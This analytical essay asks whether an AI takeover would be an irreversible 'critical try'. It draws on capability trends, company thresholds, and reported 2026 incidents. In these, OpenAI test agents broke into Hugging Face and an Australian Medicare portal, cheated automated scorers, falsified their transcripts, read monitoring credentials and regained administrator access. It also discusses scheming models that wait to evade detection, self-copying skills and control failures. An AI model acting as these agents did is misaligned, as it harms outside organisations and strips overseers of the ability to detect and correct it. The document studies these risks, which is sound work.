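METR's original dataset showed the horizon doubling smoothly, about every seven months, between 2019 and 2025. The trend has become steeper, and *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups were about four months. This is a change of slope rather than a sudden leap by one model.

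By spring 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its existing tasks. Evidence near 16 hours was also limited, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26. A sudden jump beyond 16 hours would therefore have been hard to distinguish from steady progress.

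METR has since raised the ceiling in its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, drawing on a report in The Information, that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but on these figures that has not happened yet.

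The models did much worse on the update's tests of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in messy everyday research than METR's curve implies. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the curve would predict. If a takeover would require years of good judgement under messy conditions, the threshold may be further away than the headline figures suggest.

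The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024. Since then the best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year, so this measure also shows faster progress but no obvious jump.

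Progress may be speeding up again inside at least one company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, also with great uncertainty. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

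The same study suggests that a chart can easily create or hide a jump, depending on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. He says that argument fails once the unreleased models are included, because the data then look like a continuing acceleration. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore mistake a gradual change for an abrupt one, and they will also learn of it late.

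At least one narrower ability improved much faster than its trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought". Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models could pass a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon in 2026 was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because the model came close to the test's upper limit.

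The broad averages look fairly smooth, apart from changes of slope, while some individual abilities arrive years early. This is good evidence against a weak AI becoming superintelligent overnight, but weaker evidence against an AI abruptly crossing the threshold for a takeover. An AI might lack only one ability it needs for a takeover, and that ability could arrive suddenly without changing the average much.

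### Why a smooth curve cannot locate the threshold

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, where every degree marks the same increase. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Lewis adds that a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Whether progress looks smooth therefore depends partly on the scale, which weakens the evidence both for and against a threshold.

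The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a simulated network attack that takes 32 steps to complete. Early models completed only some of the steps. The institute later recorded complete attacks in 3 of 10 runs, and later still in 6 of 10.

Suppose, to simplify, that all 32 steps are equally hard and that success on one does not affect the others. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, it completes the whole attack with probability *p*³²:

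| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

A gain of about eight percentage points on each step turns an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. The same progress looks gradual when plotted by step but like a breakthrough when plotted by completed attacks. A takeover would presumably involve far more steps, so its odds could rise steeply near the end of a long, smooth improvement in each step. However, the calculation doesn't account for attackers retrying failed steps, or for defenders noticing one step and blocking the next. Ten runs is also a small sample. If nothing had changed between the last two tests, chance alone would produce a rise this large nearly one time in five.

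Even with a perfect measure of AI capability, we could not predict when AI would cross a critical threshold without also knowing how much capability the world can withstand. Similarly, engineers who know how fast lorries are getting heavier cannot predict when a bridge will collapse unless they also know how much weight it can bear. Nobody has a measure of what the world can withstand. It depends on how quickly people repair software, how much control they hand to AI, and whether the AIs can coordinate, and time horizons and capability indices don't measure any of these.

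The curves can help estimate how long a crossing might last. Suppose an AI's chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% while its time horizon grows eightfold, or three doublings. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, people would have 21 months in that range. At 3.6 months they would have about 11, and if AI research doubled the pace again, about 5. The eightfold figure is invented, and the real one could be much larger or smaller. The curve is equally smooth in all three cases, but a developer who needs a year to understand and fix a serious problem has enough time only in the first.

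A better test would measure attack and defense together. Each year, testers could pit the best AI attackers against a realistic network and let defenders use the best AI tools they would trust in practice. If attackers won more often each year, the threshold for a unilateral advantage would probably be getting closer, whereas if they won less often even as they improved, it would be receding. Testers would still learn little about coordination, because they would be assuming that the defending AIs stay loyal.

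### What OpenAI's "Critical" level means

AI companies publish their own capability thresholds, which are easy to confuse with the one in the thesis. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only in February. It began releasing Astra to customers two days after the announcement. If "Critical" meant a decisive strategic advantage, the first critical try would already have happened.

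It means something much narrower. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach the level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This is one of the abilities Yudkowsky listed in 2022 when he explained what he meant by "dangerous". But a model that could break into these systems would not necessarily be able to permanently defeat everyone who depends on them.

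OpenAI chose its threshold to decide when it must add safeguards, and it can redefine the level or apply it as a precaution, as it did with "High" in February. Whether AIs have a decisive strategic advantage depends on what would happen if they tried to take over, regardless of how any company defines its thresholds. OpenAI also assesses one model at a time, so its designation cannot establish whether that model could take over together with a competitor's model.

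The safeguards are also partly aimed at a different danger, which is criminals misusing the model. OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These limits make misuse harder, but they do much less to stop a misaligned model from using the same abilities for itself.

Company thresholds could still serve as early markers, if the companies set them low enough and applied them honestly. Carlsmith expects many near-term arguments for an AI's safety to rest on the claim that it could not do some dangerous thing even if it tried. He points out that anyone who relies on such a claim to avoid disaster is making a critical try with respect to that claim, even before considering the AI's goals.

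Even a written threshold is difficult to apply. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' study of the company, wrote that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She had a published standard and the help of a team that had spent eleven weeks with internal data, but she still presented the conclusion as her own reading. There is no published standard for a decisive strategic advantage.

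## Could a failure past the threshold be undone?

Part of the irreversibility claim is true by definition. If people could stop an AI's attempt to take over, the AI would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. The definition leaves open whether people could regain control later.

Whether a failure can be undone depends on how soon people notice it, whether their means of correcting it still work, and how much damage remains. Nobody can measure these after a takeover, but several AI agents went out of control in 2026, and outsiders can estimate all three on a small scale from the details published by the companies and governments involved.

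### When a failure disables its own remedy

The designers of NASA's Viking 1 lander knew no technician would reach it on Mars, so they built it to accept new software by radio. The 1982 battery update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, which cut the radio link. Engineers tried to regain contact by working out which way the antenna might be facing, but none of their attempts worked.

Engineers could have corrected many other software errors with a second update, but this one was permanent because it disabled the equipment they would have used to correct it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the update channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight, so it falls if they stop working. Similarly, the lander was always out of physical reach, and the radio link only compensated for that while it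 worked.

People correct AI systems by retraining them, restricting what they can access, or shutting them down. They rely on logs and monitoring software to know when to do so. A failure that damages people's ability to do any of this is harder to undo than one that doesn't, even if it does less harm at first.

Engineers usually guard against unrecoverable failures by adding backups that do not depend on one another. One accident like Viking's rarely breaks several independent backups at once, but they protect less well against a capable AI trying to avoid correction, because it would look for whatever the backups have in common, such as an administrator's password.

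### Can people abort a critical try?

An attempt is abortable if people can call it off after it has begun and before its failure becomes final. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon. The crew gave up the landing, used the lunar module as a lifeboat and came home. The flight was a critical try for the three astronauts, because a fatal failure would have left them no second chance, but it was also abortable.

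A try is critical because of the consequences of failure. Being able to abort makes failure less likely, but it doesn't make failure reversible. It can also become too late to abort safely. If Apollo 13's oxygen tank had exploded after the planned Moon landing, the crew would probably have died, because they would already have used up much of the lunar module's supplies.

Developers can abort the launch of a powerful AI as long as every copy runs on computers they control, they can see what it is doing, and nobody relies on it so heavily that it can't be switched off. Any of these conditions can cease to hold without anyone noticing. An AI might copy itself elsewhere, or hospitals and power companies might come to rely on it. A misaligned AI that understood this would have a reason to behave well until developers could no longer abort. Developers who count on aborting therefore need to know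 when they will lose the ability, and what they could expect to see before then.

They also have to be willing to use it. OpenAI could have aborted on 27 June 2026, two weeks before its agents attacked another company, but did not.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills by having AI agents attack practice software on isolated machines. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server meant for distributing software, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

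On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in one of the hacking tests and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within two days. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route. The agents that recreated the message board came from a model that had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. The rebuild had cleared the old messages but could not remove anything the model had learned in training.

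From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat to get a passing score.

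Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its internal systems.

OpenAI then searched billions of past runs for similar behaviour and found an earlier case in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents released in parliament. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency took the portal offline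 five days later.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The table counts days from the start of each break-in.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
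| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June | April (earliest case) |
| Developer knew | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (55 days) | By 30 July |
| Public knew | 16 July (5 days) | 24 September (98 days) | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
| Known damage | Agents copied private code and data and stole credentials | Agent read internal files, with no sign that it saw patient records | A harmful software package ran on 15 systems |

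### How long did detection take?

The Medicare breach was fairly simple, but it took a long time to come to light. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that it was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government's own systems had not detected it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

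The delay before the Hugging Face attack had a different cause. OpenAI's staff saw important signs in May and June, but the leaders handling the July server failure did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI took 55 days to work out what was happening, counting from the first unintended internet access on 26 May, or nine days counting from the attack itself. The longer figure is more relevant to abortability because it covers the weeks when stopping the tests could still have prevented the attack.

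The most recent break-in in the table has the shortest detection delay, but that could easily be an artifact of when the table was compiled. A July break-in that takes six months to discover would be missing from a table compiled in the autumn, while an April one that took three months would be included. Recent incidents will therefore tend to have short delays even if detection is not improving. Hugging Face was also a conspicuous target with good detection of its own, and OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the July attack prompted a search.

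Drills would avoid this problem. A company could have a small team plant harmless misbehaviour in its systems at recorded times, without telling its monitors. The company would then know how many cases the monitors missed and how long they took to find the rest. If it repeated the drills with each new generation of models, it could see whether detection was getting slower. Proponents of the irreversibility claim should expect it to get slower as the planted behaviour becomes more sophisticated, unless defences improve much faster than they have so far. Opponents should expect AI monitors to keep pace.

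The trend gives some reason to worry. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a known vulnerability and now take about 10 hours. If so, the five days between OpenAI's email and the closure of the Medicare portal would have given other attackers plenty of time. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) reports that in late November, experts at the UK AI Security Institute warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

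### Did the means of correction survive?

They did, but the agents interfered with several of them. On 19 July an alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained full control of one of the company's servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An intruder might be able to use such credentials to hide its activity from the people looking for it.

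The agents had also falsified some of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which made it look as if the agent had run a different command. The agents did this to cheat on a test, because they wrongly believed that its scorer would read the transcripts, but the same skill would help an AI hide from investigators. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

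Hugging Face lost the use of some tools, though the attackers did not cause this. When its staff tried to analyse records of the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, so losing it altogether would have slowed the investigation.

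The worst sign for containment also came on 19 July, when agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the internal server and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents had not undone what they did, and agents with no part in the original attack could continue it.

OpenAI still stopped the agents. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down the whole family of models involved, but it found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July.

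OpenAI could do this because the models were running on computers under its control. Anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of a model if they have its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If an AI had copied its weights to strangers' computers, shutting down OpenAI's machines would not have stopped it. In July the agents used a third party's machine as a base for their attack, which is well short of running the model there.

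The UK AI Security Institute has tested the component skills an AI would need to copy itself in this way, including obtaining money and computing power, copying out its weights, and keeping the new copies running. In these simplified tests, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Models could copy weights past simple security, for example, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. These results predate the models behind the July attack, so they are better evidence of the trend than of what AI can do now.

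### What would be left after a takeover?

In the incidents so far, people have repaired most of the damage, though they can't make copied data private again. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

Reviewing past activity is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated AI chips to search its records for other cases. It has notified more than 100 organisations. A search on this scale requires intact records, available chips and staff who are free to investigate, and people might have none of these after losing control to AI.

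Governments have few good options against an AI that has already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examines three: shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. All three could do enormous harm, and he doubted that any would reliably work. They also depend on governments still being able to act together. Australia's review after the Medicare breach dealt with much milder cases and asked officials to consider deadlines for reporting them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

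People might instead recover because the AIs fail to hold on to power, perhaps after turning on one another. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would avoid such a conflict by negotiating a deal that left all of them better off and didn't require any of them to spare the Earth. This assumes they could bargain well and trust one another to keep the deal.

The July attack gives a little evidence each way. The agents developed conventions for pausing and vetoing one another's work, and they coordinated well enough to break into a company. But they also got in one another's way. In a message included in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent reported that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. Future AIs may coordinate much better, and even a poorly coordinated group could do too much damage for people to recover.

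### Why containment so far tells us so little

On an optimistic reading, AI agents got out of control and people regained it every time. In July the agents could evade some restrictions but not all, and people had time to find out and respond. These agents seem to fall in the range that Barnett and colleagues expect between harmless AI and AI that could destroy humanity. The recoveries are good evidence that people can survive and correct some serious failures.

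A record of successful containment is much weaker evidence about failures past the threshold than about failures before it. If people contain an AI, it had not crossed the threshold of decisive strategic advantage at the time, so its containment does not show that people could recover from an AI that had. Even if nobody could recover from a takeover, we would see the same record until one happened.

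Even a much longer record of successful containment would leave a serious risk possible. Suppose people had contained 100 incidents out of 100, and each had the same independent chance *p* of escaping containment. The probability of seeing no escapes would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3%. So the record could not confidently rule out a 3% risk per incident, which would be intolerable if an escape meant extinction. The real incidents are also not independent, since many came from the same company's models. And a future AI may be far more capable than the ones in the record, in which case this calculation does not apply to it.

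The July agents also made little effort to stay out of human control. They were trying to pass a test, and their activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not explain. An AI that wanted to keep power would presumably prepare for shutdown and look for somewhere else to run. So people have practice recovering from AIs that broke the rules, but very little with AIs determined to prevent the recovery.

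We may learn more from failures to respond quickly than from the successes. If OpenAI took eight weeks to find a simple breach by its own agent, it would probably have taken at least as long to find a similar one by an agent that was carefully hiding what it did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

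This argument is limited too, because OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later reran such tests with the ChatGPT software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Its automated reviewer also flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI applied it to records of the July attack. The slow response may therefore be due more to the safeguards OpenAI had left off than to any limit on what could have been detected. However, OpenAI chose those comparisons after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Drills with unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour would be a fairer test.

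## Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

OpenAI learned a good deal from the incidents of 2026, including how its agents pass messages and what they will do to get a passing score. The transfer claim is that such lessons will not be enough for the first critical try. Researchers can test more of this claim than of the other three, because AI companies release new models every few months. With each new model, researchers can check whether a safety method that worked on the last one still works.

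### How much is enough?

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that nothing carries over. He claims that not enough does, and nobody can test that without saying how much would be enough. Suppose people would launch a superintelligence only if the chance of it killing everyone were at most 1%. The share of the risk that preparation has to remove then depends on how dangerous the launch would be without any preparation. The figures here are invented:

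| Risk without preparation | Share preparation must remove to reach 1% | Risk left if preparation removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.75% | 8% |
| 30% | 96.7% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |

Two people could agree that preparation removes 90% of the risk and still disagree about whether that is enough, because one put the initial risk at 80% and the other at 10%.

Marks expects work on weaker systems to lower the risk substantially, and adds that forecasts of the risk would be much less accurate if they ignored that work. He also complains that Yudkowsky often explains how such work could fail but rarely discusses the most plausible reasons to expect it to help. But Marks doesn't give a figure either. The first row of the table is consistent with his view and still leaves an 8% chance of extinction, which Yudkowsky could fairly call too high.

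Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, commented on *Irretrievability* that the post has no argument that could settle how much the lessons from weaker systems carry over.

The year before, Barak had tried to get a figure in the discussion under his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, by asking what evidence from current AIs would change their expectations. One commenter wanted failure rates near zero on tasks that models can already do, so that models would almost never lie in their reasoning, delete a whole codebase or refuse a proper request. This is one of the few standards in the debate that a developer could fail. Another commenter warned that researchers who aim for zero will treat every fall in the rate as progress, whatever caused it. The first commenter admitted that meeting the standard probably wouldn't change their overall view, though it would make the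 optimists' case more plausible.

### Why a lesson might not carry over

Good testing can miss the conditions that matter, as it did with the slow vapour leak on Mars Observer. Yudkowsky draws the lesson that a statistical guarantee based on a sample covers only cases from the same population, and tests in a chamber on Earth come from a different population than flights to Mars.

Yudkowsky also thinks NASA had an advantage that AI developers lack. Its engineers began with a design that known physics said should work, and they used caution to keep surprises from ruining it. The same caution would not help them build a virus that makes people immortal, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. He puts alignment in the same category as the virus. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes that worked but couldn't predict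 which new ones would.

One commenter under the post was suspicious of this reasoning because forecasters usually find that nothing is truly unique and that similar cases teach them at least something. The commenter thought people should start out doubting that one future step will differ crucially from all earlier ones, but would count it as important evidence if safety staff at AI companies reported learning a great deal from one model to the next.

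Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over how many differences between the tests and the critical case it takes to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky's side thinks one is probably enough. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, seems either to think it takes more or to expect each to be less likely. Suppose there are ten independent differences, any of which could ruin a safety method. Reasonable people could put the chance that each does so at 5% or at 20%. The method would survive about 60% of the time at 5%, and about 11% of the time at 20%.

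Yudkowsky's example of the trustee describes a different problem. You can't find out whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by lending them ten, even if they are the same person and no smarter when they get the billion. A clever thief would return the ten dollars. A capable AI might likewise wait for a good moment to misbehave, which would make its failure different from the vapour explosion in Mars Observer's pipes.

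Disguising a test solves only part of the problem. A thief who doesn't know they are being tested may still return ten dollars because it isn't worth the trouble of stealing. Similarly, an AI that is sure its situation is real may behave well only because it can see that a takeover would fail.

Lessons can also stop applying when developers change how they build AI. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes one such change in GPT-6 Astra, a technique called recurrent depth. Part of the model's reasoning no longer appears in ordinary language, which makes it harder to monitor. Companies monitor agents partly by reading their chain of thought, and the technique could make this less effective. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first press report had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had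 limited its use of the technique.

In reply to worries about new methods, Barak argued that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, people should expect it to take longer and should worry less about developing the current kind of AI. A commenter answered that both routes might work and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Barak called this position somewhat anti-empirical because no evidence about today's methods could count against it. The commenter denied that and said the evidence already suggested that today's main methods would fail. Barak then agreed that current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need new ones. His optimism depends on researchers seeing the old methods fail early enough to replace them.

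### Barak's series of models and Greenblatt's gap

A commenter thought developers were solving problems A, B and C, such as jailbreaks, and hoping the solutions would help with a separate problem D, an AI that tries to take over. Barak, who works at OpenAI, replied that he prefers to think of a long series of problems, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, in which developers only ever have to get from the problems they have already met to the next one. In his account the models also form a series, M₁, M₂ and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more.

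Barak argued that this series could end in a surprise takeover only if some model Mₙ developed a tendency to pursue its own goals in secret. That model would also have to care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and lie in wait until some successor, Mₙ₊ₖ, could act. He finds this very unlikely. He expects a tendency towards secret misbehaviour to change gradually, if at all, from model to model, so that researchers would see it well before superintelligence.

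He made the same point with Soares's story about Bob, the mock dictator of a small town. In reality there would be many generations of Bobs, who would work as interns, then as junior and senior staff, and might eventually run a real town and a province. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. This is a good argument against long conspiracies that start with weak models, since a model that botches its work would probably botch its deceptions too. It applies less to models that begin to scheme only once they are good at it.

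Greenblatt replied by asking Barak to suppose that scheming AIs are allies, so that Mₙ doesn't mind whether it or a successor takes over. It would then make sense for Mₙ to wait. In his scenario, scheming AIs can reliably avoid detection above capability level X, and AIs can collectively take over at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can only study schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y.

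For example, suppose X is at M₁₀ and Y is at M₂₀. Researchers catch some of the first nine models scheming and develop a training method that seems to stop it. M₁₀ to M₁₉ then pass every test, which would happen whether the method worked or the models were hiding their scheming. M₂₀ is the first model whose behaviour could show which is true, but by then it is too late.

Schemers just below X don't solve the problem either, because they are hard to catch. When a method seems to stop their scheming, researchers can't tell whether it removed the bad goal or made the model slightly better at concealing it. Greenblatt suggested deliberately training schemers whose goals conflict with those of other AIs. These would have less reason to wait for a successor, and might take risks or agree to reveal themselves as part of a deal.

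He called the example relatively pessimistic, though not totally implausible. He agreed that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but thought this could easily go badly. Capable models are expensive, so researchers may have few distinct schemers to study and may be in a great hurry. Barak accepted that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study. He still expected useful results from current models, even if the finding is that the problem gets worse with scale and nobody has a good solution.

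In the later thread under *Irretrievability*, Greenblatt described the hope that people can study a given kind of misalignment if it appears early, and that if it appears late, AIs without it can do a great deal of safety research first. His own example is the worst case for this hope, because the misalignment appears early enough to spoil the AIs' research but is too well hidden for anyone to study.

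### A test from one generation to the next

The size of the gap between X and Y is hard to measure, but researchers can measure how well a safety method survives a change of model. They can use the earlier test for false reports, applying the old fix unchanged and comparing the result with an unfixed copy of the new model. Two quantities are enough to describe the result:

- Share removed = 1 − (failure rate with the method ÷ failure rate without it)
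- Survival = share removed in the new model ÷ share removed in the old one

In that invented case, the fix cut false reports from 20% to 2% of tasks, removing 90% of them. If the next model makes false reports in 20% of tasks without the fix and 9% with it, the fix removes 55% of them, and survival is 55 ÷ 90, or about 61%.

"Unchanged" means the same training data and the same procedure, with no new search for settings. Researchers should also run a second version in which they can rework the method for a fixed time, say two weeks. The first version tests whether the fix carries over, and the second tests whether the skill of making fixes does. Critics of the transfer claim need only the second version to make their case, as long as developers will have two weeks when it matters. If researchers also wrote down beforehand where they expected the fix to fail, the test would show whether they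 understand why it works or only know that it does.

A company could try longer jumps now by applying a 2024 method to a 2026 model. Long jumps matter because small losses may compound. A method that keeps 90% of its effect each generation has about 35% left after ten generations, while one that keeps 99% has about 90% left. A test on a single pair of models would need very many trials to tell these two rates apart.

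Nobody appears to have published the complete test, though several studies come close to parts of it.

### Fixes that carried over, and one that didn't

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, including Barak. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell by about 97% in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

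This is good evidence that a fix can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, which is part of what critics of the transfer claim need to show. But the researchers trained each model separately, and both belong to the same generation, so the result doesn't test whether a fix carries over from one generation to the next. The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

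A commenter on Barak's side of the debate, who had worked on the same study, disagreed with his claim that failed alignment would be visible by default. The commenter expected the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero, and so look like success, as models get better at recognising tests and companies train away the misbehaviour they catch.

A second line of research studies how people could supervise AI that is smarter than they are. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models did better than their weak teachers, but usually not as well as they would have with correct labels. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents at Anthropic and measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. The share is 0 if the strong model only matches its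 weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But the models were tiny. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the student had four billion. The best method also worked on new sets of maths and coding problems, while another worked on maths but failed on coding.

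Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's own training systems to try one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 in the laboratory, on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. It improved the results by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account calls it only one of the best, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested on Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect the problem was their own setup, which asked Sonnet 4 only for a one-word choice between two answers and did not let it reason first.

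This result only modestly supports the transfer claim. It concerns a single method, and the researchers may be right about the cause. But their explanation is that the method depended on a signal that was strong in the small model and weak in the large one, which is itself an example of a lesson failing to carry over.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for ways to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open-weight models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

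In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI trained models to get high scores from an automated judge. The quality of their answers rose at first and then fell as the models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. To guard against the same problem, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks at once and kept another one hidden from the agents. When they let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

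According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. All ten methods also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The improvement persisted when the methods were applied to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. It also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

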